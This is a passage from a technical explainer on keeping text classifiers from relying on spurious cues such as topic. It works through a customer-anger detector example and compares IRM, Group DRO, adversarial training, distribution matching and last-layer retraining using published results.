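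A classifier that can recognise the topic may satisfy IRM's constraint while still using "today", by learning to interpret the word differently in each topic. IRM is therefore most likely to remove such a cue when the model is simple and gives each word one weight, or when the texts don't reveal their topic.

The other limit is that as a cue becomes rarer, the penalty for using it shrinks faster than the gain. If "today" appeared in every message, using it would reduce the total loss by 0.040, and λ would need to be about 1.4 for the penalty to cancel that gain. If it appeared in a tenth of messages, the gain and the gradients would be a tenth as large, but the penalty would be a hundredth as large because it squares the gradients. λ would then need to be about 14.

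### Combinations missing from the training data

The constraint does not apply to feature values that appear in only one environment. A related problem arises when the classifier, once in use, encounters a value that appeared in none of the training environments. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem in terms of support, the set of values that can occur in a distribution.

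The analysis covers linear classifiers and assumes that the real features determine the label, apart from random noise, and leave a clear gap between the labels. If the real features later take values that the training data didn't cover, no method can guarantee good results, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere.

If the training data does cover them, both ordinary training and IRM reach the lowest possible worst-case error when every combination of real and spurious features that occurs in use also occurred in training. Both fail when the spurious features take new values.

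An empty cell is a simple case of a missing combination. If there are no calm billing messages, no environment shows calm wording next to "invoice". Generated calm billing messages can fill that gap, but they don't prepare the classifier for a new topic, such as a mobile app, whose vocabulary appears in neither billing nor delivery messages.

The theorem describes the best solutions with unlimited data, so it doesn't mean ordinary training is safe whenever all four cells contain examples. In the earlier experiment with 300 numbers, the model learned the shortcut even though another feature was always right.

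Ahuja and colleagues also show why IRM may not help with texts that people have labelled carefully. In one example, the real feature always equals the label, and a spurious feature agrees with it at different rates in different environments. Any classifier that gives the real feature more weight than the spurious one makes no errors in any training environment. If the loss counts errors, all of these classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint, even those that use the spurious feature, and adding more environments does not change this.

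They argue that most human-labelled data is like this, since annotators judge the content and ignore the background. The company's annotators probably do the same when they read a message to decide whether the customer is angry. IRM is more useful when the real features leave some uncertainty about the label that the spurious feature reduces. Topic does this when wording predicts the label correctly only 70% of the time.

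Their remedy is to penalise the variance of the classifier's output, which discourages the classifier from using more information than it needs. On a test problem with fully informative features and three environments, the error rate was 42% with ordinary training and 45% with IRM, and adding the penalty reduced both to zero. With six environments and the penalty, the error rate was 2% with ordinary training but 43% with IRM.

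### Problems with IRM even when the environments are suitable

IRMv1 checks only one number per environment, so it can accept a classifier that the full constraint would reject. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this makes IRMv1 worse than ordinary training. In the company's terms, wording predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both environments, while topic does so 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other.

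The example uses squared loss and a predictor that should output a number near 1 for one label and near −1 for the other. The full version of IRM ignores topic and outputs 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the wording. The scalar version, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, outputs about 0.96 when both wording and topic point to "angry" and 0.29 when only wording does. This version relies on topic even more than ordinary training does.

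| | Average training loss | Loss when topic is right only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.155 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.16 | 0.38 |

All three would still classify every message the same way, because wording is the stronger signal, but they differ in confidence. Adding more environments doesn't fix the scalar version if topic matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on an image version of the problem, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

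They also found that exact invariance is fragile. In another example, the scalar version found the right predictor from three environments. But when they changed the rates by up to half a percentage point, to imitate a finite sample, the only acceptable predictor was one that always outputs zero. In an environment with 500 messages, the measured accuracy of a signal that is right 70% of the time will typically be off by about two points by chance. The company would therefore need a moderate λ, large enough to discourage the use of topic but small enough to tolerate accidental differences in wording.

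IRM can also fail when there are too few environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) model texts or images as a mixture of stable features and features that vary by environment. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best stable predictor only when there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, its solution relies on the varying features.

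Two environments are enough when only one feature varies, but a topic has many words, and their frequencies may not all change together. If the company used two regional offices as environments, differences in products, slang and customer type could easily outnumber the two environments.

For non-linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalised objective and behave like the invariant predictor on almost all training data, yet act like an ordinarily trained classifier in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor. But a large language model has enough capacity to recognise environments and behave differently in each, so a low penalty on the training data doesn't prove invariance.

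### Results with constructed shortcuts

The most encouraging evidence for text comes from Grunenwald and colleagues, who trained classifiers on shortcuts with the three origins described earlier. They used a frozen DistilBERT to turn each text into 768 numbers and trained only a linear classifier on top. Ordinary training and IRMv1 therefore adjusted the same parameters, which made the comparison clean.

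The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four categories a news article belonged to, and whether a film description was for a thriller or a romance. To create shortcuts produced by the label, the researchers inserted a neutral word throughout each text. In the book reviews, for example, the inserted word, "moon" or "sun", matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test data. To create shortcuts from a common cause, they made the inserted word follow a hidden variable that also influenced the label. To create shortcuts through selection, they kept or dropped texts according to an existing property, such as star rating or length.

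These are the accuracies after the shortcut reversed, with ordinary training first and IRM second:

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training set, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected for a method that stops using a helpful cue. Where the shortcut came from mattered less than whether its strength varied between environments while the real signal stayed the same.

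The next experiment varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two environments. With no difference, IRM had nothing to detect and behaved like ordinary training. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy after the reversal tended to rise as the difference grew.

The experiments favoured IRM in several ways. The researchers built the environments, inserted most of the shortcuts, and kept the labels equally common in every environment, which avoids the base-rate problem that topic environments have. In the experiments with inserted words, they also added noise to the training labels, which makes a model more likely to rely on a shortcut. With a label-produced shortcut in book reviews, ordinary training scored 41% after the reversal without label noise and 6% when a quarter of the labels were flipped, while IRM stayed at about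 67%. On news articles without label noise, ordinary training scored 81% and IRM 73%, so IRM didn't help when the text already predicted the label well.

They also chose λ = 100 because it did best, or nearly best, on the reversed data in 31 of 48 settings. A company wouldn't normally have such data when it trains its classifier, but the choice probably didn't matter much, since most penalties they tried gave similar results. The detailed results of this search appear to contain an error. The rows for common-cause shortcuts list ordinary training as more accurate than IRM at every penalty, dataset and noise level, which contradicts the main results and the accompanying text. Those rows may mistakenly contain accuracies on familiar data.

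### Gender in biographies and actors in reviews

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a correlation already present in Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled by profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the usual gender for their profession, while in the test data none did.

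Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies, such as physician and nurse, than for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse. When professions are hard to tell apart, gender is a more useful cue, so ordinary training relies on it more. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

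The words about gender were real, but the researchers resampled the biographies to create the two environments and flipped a quarter of the training labels. The company could do much the same with its messages and topics, but only if it had already labelled the topics.

The last experiment used actors' names in film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, a program replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman for positive reviews or Adam Sandler for negative ones. The names matched the labels perfectly in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. A language model may already associate these actors with good or bad films, so the names may not be neutral.

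| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Actor matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Actor contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the actors' names but less accurate overall. With λ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, about the same as with ordinary training, but the classifier still relied heavily on the names.

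The strong penalty also overcorrected for positive reviews. Replacing an actor's name with Adam Sandler's should have misled the classifier, but it raised accuracy on positive reviews by about five points. On negative reviews, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Averaging the two effects made the classifier look less dependent on the actors than it was. The company should therefore compare angry and calm messages separately, as it would when looking for bias in an ordinary classifier.

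### Natural environments and larger models

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov studied natural language inference, moving step by step from an artificial problem to a real one.

They began with one-letter "sentences" and an added letter that matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the added letter always pointed to the wrong answer, ordinary training scored 0% and IRM 100%. Next, they put artificial tokens into real sentences and trained the whole of BERT:

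| How often the token matches the label | Ordinary training | IRM | Trained without tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

IRM still helped, but its largest gain was about four points, and it didn't fully remove the shortcut. BERT could already do the task well from the sentences themselves, so ordinary training depended much less on the tokens than it had on the added letter. The company should expect something similar if a modern language model can reliably recognise anger from the wording.

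For real shortcuts, such as negation words that suggest a contradiction, Dranker and colleagues had to build environments indirectly. They trained a model on the shortcut alone, for example by showing it only the second sentence. They then sorted the training examples by whether this model was right, wrong or unsure, and drew different proportions of each for the two environments. IRM did better than ordinary training when the shortcut changed, but the gains were small and varied a lot between runs. IRM worked best when the shortcut was strong and common and the dataset was large. With less data or a rarer shortcut, ordinary training did better. IRMv1's penalty shrinks for rare cues, which is consistent with IRM needing a common shortcut.

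Natural environments are even harder to use. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the same study found limited benefits from using the genres of a language-inference dataset as environments, and better results from environments constructed to differ in a known shortcut. The genres resemble the company's topics much more than the constructed environments do. They differ from one another in many ways at once, but the shortcut that matters may be equally strong in all of them.

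Broader comparisons have given similar results. Dranker and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common, image-only test suite for methods that aim to work on new kinds of data, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training beat them all, including IRM. IRM also showed no consistent advantage under the naturally occurring changes in the WILDS benchmark, which includes text. Peyrard and colleagues adapted IRM to language modelling, where it helped more clearly in controlled tests of bias removal than on broad, mixed collections of text.

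These results are consistent with the large gains from constructed shortcuts. In those experiments, the shortcut was stronger than the real signal, and its strength was the main difference between environments. A company with naturally occurring environments can check both conditions on a labelled sample before it tries IRM.

### A case study in toxicity

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested IRM on a problem that closely resembles the company's. They wanted to detect toxic comments without relying on whether they mentioned a particular group. They built two training environments from news site comments, in which mentioning the group matched toxicity 80% and 90% of the time, and a test set in which it matched only 10% of the time. In every environment, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group.

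| Group mentioned | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| People with mental illness or a learning disability | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM improved test accuracy for three of the four groups, but accuracy stayed well below the 80% the researchers estimated for a classifier that ignored the group. When they gave the classifiers an extra number to indicate whether the comment mentioned the group, accuracy for comments about Black people fell by about nine points with ordinary training and two with IRM. This suggests that IRM reduced the classifier's reliance on the group but did not eliminate it.

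Adragna and colleagues suspected that the IRM model had instead learned to use comment length. They represented each comment first as the sum of its word vectors, which preserves some information about length, and then as their average, which removes it. IRM scored 62.3% on the test set with sums and 50%, the same as guessing, with averages. Ordinary training fell from 56.5% to 12%.

Length is a plausible explanation, but averaging also makes the numbers smaller, while the extra number for the group stays at 0 or 1. A classifier with a penalty on large weights might then favour the group because it is a larger feature, as in the earlier experiment where a shortcut was ten times as large as the real signal. Either way, a feature can be stable across the training environments even if it has nothing to do with the task. If angry customers wrote longer messages about both bills and parcels, IRM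 could keep length as a feature. The classifier could then fail when the company added a chat form that allowed only 100 characters.

### Choosing the penalty

The toxicity study tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the best partly by accuracy on the test set. Arjovsky and colleagues used their test set similarly for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours match the labels in training and mostly contradict them in testing. IRM reached 66.9% test accuracy and ordinary training 17%. When Kamath and colleagues repeated that experiment with squared loss and chose among IRM models using only the training environments, the chosen model had a notably higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

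The company would face the same problem when choosing λ. A small penalty tends to give better accuracy on familiar messages, because topic helps predict anger there. To see the benefit of a larger penalty, the company needs labelled messages in which the link between topic and anger is weaker or reversed. If it has only a few, it can keep them out of training and use them to compare penalties, with different messages for the final test. If it has many, adding them to the training data would reduce the correlation directly.

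## Other training methods that use topic annotations

IRM treats topics as environments, but a company that has annotated its messages by topic can also use those annotations in other ways. It can train the classifier to do better on the topic-label cell where it does worst, remove topic from the classifier's internal representation, or make that representation similar across topics. These methods need topic annotations only during training, and the finished classifier takes only the text as input.

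### Training for the worst cell

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss in the worst cell instead of the average over all texts:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g is a cell, and n_g is the number of texts in it. Every training text therefore needs both a topic and a label.

In the earlier example, wording points to the correct label 70% of the time. Ordinary training combines wording with topic, because that gives the lowest average loss. Group DRO ignores topic:

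| Predictor | Average loss | Loss in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Wording only | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Wording and topic | 0.45 | 1.40 |

A predictor's loss on any mixture of the four cells is at most its loss on the worst cell. The swap in complaints changes only the proportions of the cells, so the wording-only predictor's loss stays at 0.61. This guarantee doesn't cover a new topic, because a new topic isn't a mixture of the old cells.

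Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a way to train for this objective that takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. The program keeps a weight for each cell and raises it when the cell's loss is high. It then multiplies each text's loss by the current weight of its cell.

Reweighting, by contrast, sets the weights in advance from the cell sizes. This matters when some cells are harder than others. On MultiNLI, drawing equally from every cell gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rarest cell to the detriment of the others.

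Group DRO typically fails when the model memorises its training data. A large network can fit every training text, which brings the loss close to zero in all cells and leaves no worst cell to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI to this point, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with Group DRO. With early stopping, it was 66.0% with ordinary training and 77.7% with Group DRO. A stronger penalty on large weights worked well for images but didn't help BERT.

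Small cells are the easiest to memorise, so the researchers also tried adding C/√n_g to each cell's loss, where C is a constant the developer chooses. For the company, this adds 0.1C to the small cells and 0.05C to the large ones, so training puts more emphasis on the small cells. On bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Setting C too high improved accuracy on the small cells but reduced it on the large ones.

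### Removing topic from the representation

Adversarial training adds a second predictor to the classifier. An encoder h turns the text into numbers, c predicts the label from those numbers, and a tries to predict the topic from them:

$$\min_{h,c}\ \max_a\ \big[L_Y(c\circ h)-\lambda L_T(a\circ h)\big]$$

L_Y is the label loss and L_T is the topic loss. Gradient reversal is the usual way to train all three parts together. The topic predictor learns normally, but a layer between it and the encoder multiplies the gradient passed back to the encoder by −λ, so L_T updates the encoder in the direction that makes the topic harder to predict.

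Adversarial training needs a topic for every training text, and it can remove useful information when topic and label are correlated. Suppose the encoder kept only whether the customer was angry, which is ideal for the task. The adversary could still predict the topic correctly 80% of the time in the company's data by guessing "billing" for angry messages and "delivery" for calm ones. Training would therefore penalise this encoder, and with a large λ it would start to remove the information about anger as well.

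The encoder can also keep topic information that training is meant to remove. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a case where topic and label agree on all the examples closest to the decision boundary. An encoder that retains some topic information can then separate the labels by a wider margin than a clean encoder, without improving the topic predictor's performance. Such an encoder therefore scores better on the combined objective.

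A related method, LEACE, erases whatever a linear classifier could use to recognise an attribute. When Ravuru and Srivastava used it to erase negation on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy with BERT fell from 62.1% to 35.2%, while with RoBERTa it stayed at 71.3%. Negation correlates with contradiction, so erasing it from BERT may have removed information about the label too.

### Matching topics overall or within each label

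Distribution matching avoids the second predictor. It adds a penalty for differences between topics in the distribution of the classifier's outputs or internal representation. Veitch and colleagues apply it to the output f(X), using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. There are two versions:

$$\text{Overall: } \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid \text{billing}),\,P(f(X)\mid \text{delivery})\big)$$

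$$\text{Within labels: } \sum_y \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid \text{billing},y),\,P(f(X)\mid \text{delivery},y)\big)$$

The first requires topics, and the second requires both topics and labels. The two generally conflict when topic and label are correlated, and the right choice depends on how the data was generated.

Anger produces the wording of a complaint. Suppose a detector that ignores topic flags 90% of angry messages and 10% of calm ones. It flags 74% of billing messages and 26% of delivery messages because more of the billing customers are angry. The overall penalty increases with this difference, but the within-label penalty does not, because the detector flags 90% of angry messages in both topics. This holds whether the correlation between topic and anger comes from double charges or from a selective archive.

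The causal direction reverses when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, because the text influences the vote. In the earlier example, book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote more generously, so the predictor should ignore sentiment. The qualities that make a review useful, such as detail, are unrelated to sentiment, so a good predictor's scores should match overall between positive and negative reviews.

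Among the reviews voted helpful, the positive and negative ones shouldn't match. A book review can get helpful votes without much detail, but a shoe review needs more. Since more of the positive reviews are about books, the helpful positive reviews will be less detailed on average than the helpful negative ones. Matching within labels would prevent the predictor from using this real difference.

Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor unaffected by the unwanted attribute must satisfy the within-label condition if the label produces the text. If the text produces the label and a common cause links the attribute to the label, the predictor must satisfy the overall condition. If the text produces the label and selection creates the link, the predictor must satisfy the within-label condition, provided that the parts of the text affected by the attribute add no useful information about the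 label.

Although the company's staff chose each label after reading the message, the within-label penalty is still appropriate if the labels reliably record how the customer felt. If staff judged billing complaints more harshly than delivery complaints, the labels would depend on topic, and neither penalty would correct them.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a signal correlated with the rating, then changed that signal in the test reviews. The within-label penalty reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%. The overall penalty achieved 2.8% at best, and strong overall penalties damaged accuracy.

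In another experiment, the label was whether a product had the "Clothing" tag, and a program swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The overall penalty made predictions *more* sensitive to the swap than using no penalty. On MultiNLI, the within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the overall penalty didn't. When the within-label penalty was too strong, the model gave every text the same label, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

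The penalty is hard to estimate when a cell contains few examples. In a training batch of 32 messages, the company would have only about three angry delivery messages to compare with the angry billing messages. Matching distributions also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour on each text. A detector could flag 90% of angry messages in both topics and still change its answer when someone replaces "invoice" with "parcel" in a message.

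### Removing place names from native-language identification

Kumar and colleagues built an adversarial method for identifying writers' native languages, a task in which their classifier had relied on place names. They had no topic labels, so they scored how strongly each word was associated with each language and used the scores to give each text a distribution over topics. The company couldn't copy this step directly, because the words most associated with anger include insults.

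Their training alternates between two tasks, after an initial round of ordinary training:

1. Freeze the encoder and train a topic predictor on its output.
2. Freeze the topic predictor and train the encoder and label predictor. The label should stay predictable, while the topic predictor should give every topic the same probability.

With a single topic predictor, the second step appeared to work, but the predictor could recover the topics as soon as it trained again, because the encoder had only stored them in a different form. Kumar and colleagues therefore train a new topic predictor in every round and keep the old ones. Each update in the second step uses one of these predictors, picked at random, so the encoder's changes have to work against the earlier predictors as well as the latest.

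They tested the method on Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages and on English-test essays by speakers of eleven. The essays answered eight different prompts, and the researchers left out one prompt at a time to see how well the classifier handled a new subject. These are the accuracies:

| Method | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, new prompt | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
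|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Alternating, LDA topics | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Alternating, word-association topics | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

Gradient reversal reduced the essay classifier's accuracy to near the 9% expected from guessing. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient reversal is unstable and works better for simple categories than for a distribution over topics. Their own method improved accuracy by two points on new prompts, with almost no loss on familiar ones. The choice of topic representation had an even larger effect, since the same training with LDA topics did much worse than ordinary training.

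On Reddit, their method was less accurate than ordinary training on both sets of forums, but it reduced reliance on place names. When the researchers masked the 20 most typical words for each language in posts from the Europe forums, accuracy fell by 10 points, compared with 20 points for the ordinary classifier. Posts from the other forums contained fewer of those words, but the classifier didn't use enough other evidence to outperform ordinary training there. In one of two analyses, country names such as Greece and Romania were still among the influential words.

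### Emotion classification with one topic missing

In their tests with one topic left out, Wegge and Klinger also compared gradient reversal with a simpler method, masking topic words. They used six datasets with 8 to 13 BERTopic topics each and fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa classifier for each left-out topic.

For masking, they replaced the ten most typical words of each topic with an ellipsis. For gradient reversal, they set λ to 0.1 because every larger value they tried lowered performance considerably. Some of the datasets also had labels for appraisals, meaning how a person judged an event, such as whether it was under their control. The scores are F1 on the missing topics, averaged over three runs:

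| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | Masking | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR, 7,666 self-reports | Emotion | 59 | 59 | 65 |
| enISEAR, 1,001 self-reports | Emotion | 69 | 54 | 68 |
| crowd-enVENT, 6,600 self-reports | Emotion | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| SSEC, 4,870 tweets | Emotion | 46 | 37 | 23 |
| Tales, 10,339 fairy-tale sentences | Emotion | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| enISEAR | Appraisal | 70 | 56 | 54 |
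| crowd-enVENT | Appraisal | 63 | 61 | 44 |
| APPReddit, 780 Reddit posts | Appraisal | 66 | 56 | 56 |

Gradient reversal helped most on ISEAR, where the score under ordinary training had dropped the most on topics missing from the training data. It even raised the score on familiar topics, from 68 to 71. One ISEAR writer described the unexpected death of a close friend. A classifier trained without the topic of death predicted joy, perhaps because "friends" suggested the topic of love. When trained with gradient reversal, the classifier correctly predicted sadness.

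Performance on appraisal prediction fell by 10 to 19 points. Wegge and Klinger conclude that a classifier has to infer appraisals from the topic, whereas people also express emotions in other ways. In one dataset, for example, writers tended to describe events related to COVID-19 as outside anyone's control. Topic is therefore legitimate evidence for predicting appraisals, as it is for identifying urgent messages.

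The collapse on SSEC is harder to explain. Wegge and Klinger suggest that the classifier relied so heavily on topic that it couldn't find enough other signal. But with ordinary training, it scored 47 on familiar topics and 46 on missing ones, a surprisingly small gap for a classifier that relies heavily on topic. Gradient reversal may have failed to train properly, as it did on Kumar and colleagues' essays. The topics may also have overlapped with the emotions, since one topic was swearing.

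A smaller gap between scores on familiar and missing topics doesn't by itself show that a method worked. For appraisals on enISEAR, gradient reversal reduced the gap from five points to two, but only because the score on familiar topics fell from 75 to 56.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining needs far fewer topic labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting, which trains a classifier in the ordinary way, freezes everything except its last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. The method assumes that ordinary training learns the useful features but gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

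In the company's example, an ordinary last layer might add or subtract 1.39 for topic and 0.85 for wording. Retraining that layer on a balanced set would bring the 1.39 to about zero and leave the 0.85 unchanged. Only the messages in the balanced set need topic labels.

Some later studies reported gains even when the retraining set was as unbalanced as the original data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They varied the balance of the cells in each stage and found that retraining helped substantially only when its data was better balanced than the original training data. Methods that appeared to need no group labels had mostly balanced the cells indirectly, for example by balancing the labels. On MultiNLI, whose labels, like the company's, are already balanced, ordinary training did better than any retraining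 without group labels.

Last-layer retraining fails if the useful features never reach the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks can discard these features in earlier layers. They improve worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from every layer. On MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining BERT's last layer cut worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, while a variant that also fine-tuned the model reached 68.6%. With RoBERTa, retraining only the last layer made almost no difference.

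The worst cell contained only 87 test examples, so each accuracy measured on it has a margin of error of about 10 points. The drop with BERT is well outside that margin, but many of the smaller differences between methods are not.

### Recent results and what the benchmarks test

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the two standard text benchmarks in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Their own method, SCER, combines a worst-cell loss with a form of matching. It computes the average representation of each cell, then penalises the classifier for using directions that separate topics within a label and rewards it for using directions that separate labels within a topic.

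| Method | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 85.4% | 66.8% | 80.9% |
| Resampling | 73.3% | 82.2% | 72.3% | 77.2% |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| SCER | 74.0% | 81.7% | 76.8% | 80.4% |

SCER had the highest worst-group accuracy on both MultiNLI and CivilComments, but it led the next-best methods by less than one point, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Group DRO did better than resampling on MultiNLI and worse on CivilComments, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern with reweighting. A company therefore has little reason to adopt a complicated method before trying simple ones.

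SCER had a clearer advantage in an image experiment with coloured digits, where one of the four cells was missing from training. Worst-group accuracy was 59.6% with SCER, 44.1% with Group DRO and 9.7% with ordinary training. Nobody knows yet whether this advantage carries over to missing combinations of topic and label in text.

CivilComments tests only mentions of demographic groups and MultiNLI only negation words, so neither text benchmark tests topic in general. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses CivilComments, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) uses both. On CivilComments, Hill and colleagues, like many others, merge all the demographic groups into one yes-or-no feature, so a comment about Muslims and a comment about women can fall into the same cell.

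In MultiNLI, 76% of the training examples with a negation word are contradictions, calculated from the cell counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). That is close to the company's 80%, but a simple search can find negation words, whereas topics are harder to define, often overlap, and come with annotation errors. A method that works on these benchmarks might therefore do worse with 20 topics from BERTopic.

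### Combining these methods with augmentation

If balanced augmentation already makes the classifier ignore topic, another method adds settings to tune but has little benefit. Combining methods makes sense when a topic-label cell is empty, when real and generated texts differ noticeably, or when tests show that the classifier still uses topic.

Group DRO can't give weight to an empty cell, so the company would first have to generate messages for it and should check their labels carefully. Suppose 60 of the 400 calm billing messages are really angry, as in the earlier example. A detector that gives the true emotion a 90% probability has an average loss of 0.11 in a correctly labelled cell and 0.43 in the calm billing cell. Group DRO would concentrate on the mislabelled messages and push the detector towards labelling angry billing messages as calm.

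If generated messages are recognisable, the company can train on the augmented data and then retrain the last layer on real messages only, so that whether a message is real or generated can't predict the label during retraining. It could set aside 50 real messages from each cell for this, but that would leave only half of the real messages in each small cell for the first round of training. The resulting 200 messages are also few for a last layer with 768 inputs, so the company would need a strong penalty on large weights.

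Balancing also removes the main conflict in adversarial training and distribution matching. Once half of the messages in each topic are angry, anger no longer helps predict the topic. The encoder can therefore discard topic without discarding anger, and a detector that matches distributions across topics within each label also matches them overall. Before balancing, the company would have had to use the within-label version of either method, for example by training one topic predictor on angry messages and another on calm ones.

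None of these methods fixes biased labels. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, studied tweets whose labels associated African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained with existing debiasing methods still flagged too many harmless tweets in that dialect. The researchers then used GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and changed the label if a classifier rated the translation harmless. Training on the corrected labels reduced the bias more than the debiasing methods did. If the company's staff had wrongly labelled ordinary billing messages as angry, the company should relabel those messages before changing the training method.

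The company would also need enough real messages from the small cells to choose λ, C or when to stop training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on small, strongly biased image datasets and found that having few minority examples made such choices unreliable. With 20 validation messages in a cell, one message changes the cell's measured accuracy by five percentage points, which is more than many of the differences between these methods.

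## Testing whether the classifier generalises to new distributions

Once the company has trained its anger detector, it needs to test whether the detector ignores topic. A classifier can pass one kind of test and fail another, so the company should know what it can conclude from each.

| Test set | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Known topics, balanced labels | 50 original messages from each cell | Whether the detector does worse where topic points to the wrong label |
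| Known topics, reversed correlation | Messages sent after the invoices improve and the courier gets worse | Whether accuracy survives a real reversal, including any change in how customers write |
| Topics absent from training | Messages about a new mobile app | Whether the detector recognises anger in unfamiliar vocabulary |
| Another source | Chats from a partner company | Whether accuracy survives when topics, writers and format all change together |

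The balanced set is the easiest to build, and the company can use the classifier's accuracy on each of its four cells to calculate the average accuracy for any other mix of those cells. That calculation assumes that customers keep writing the same way, which the company can confirm only with messages sent after a real reversal. A poor result on the partner's chats is the hardest to interpret because the partner's staff may have a different idea of what counts as angry. The company should therefore relabel a sample of those chats itself.

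### Average accuracy, worst group and gap

Suppose the company tests two detectors. The old topic rule gives the right label in the aligned cells and the wrong label in the reversed cells.

| | Relies on topic | Ignores topic |
|---|---|---|
| Angry billing (aligned) | 97% | 85% |
| Calm delivery (aligned) | 95% | 83% |
| Calm billing (reversed) | 42% | 82% |
| Angry delivery (reversed) | 50% | 86% |
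| Average, original 80/20 mix | 86% | 84% |
| Average, balanced labels | 71% | 84% |
| Average, after the swap | 56% | 84% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 42% | 82% |
| Gap, aligned minus reversed | 50 points | 0 points |

On the original mix, the detector that relies on topic looks slightly better. It gets more than half of the reversed messages wrong, but these are only a fifth of the test set.

If A is the average accuracy in the aligned cells, R is the average in the reversed cells, and a share p of the messages fits the topic rule, then

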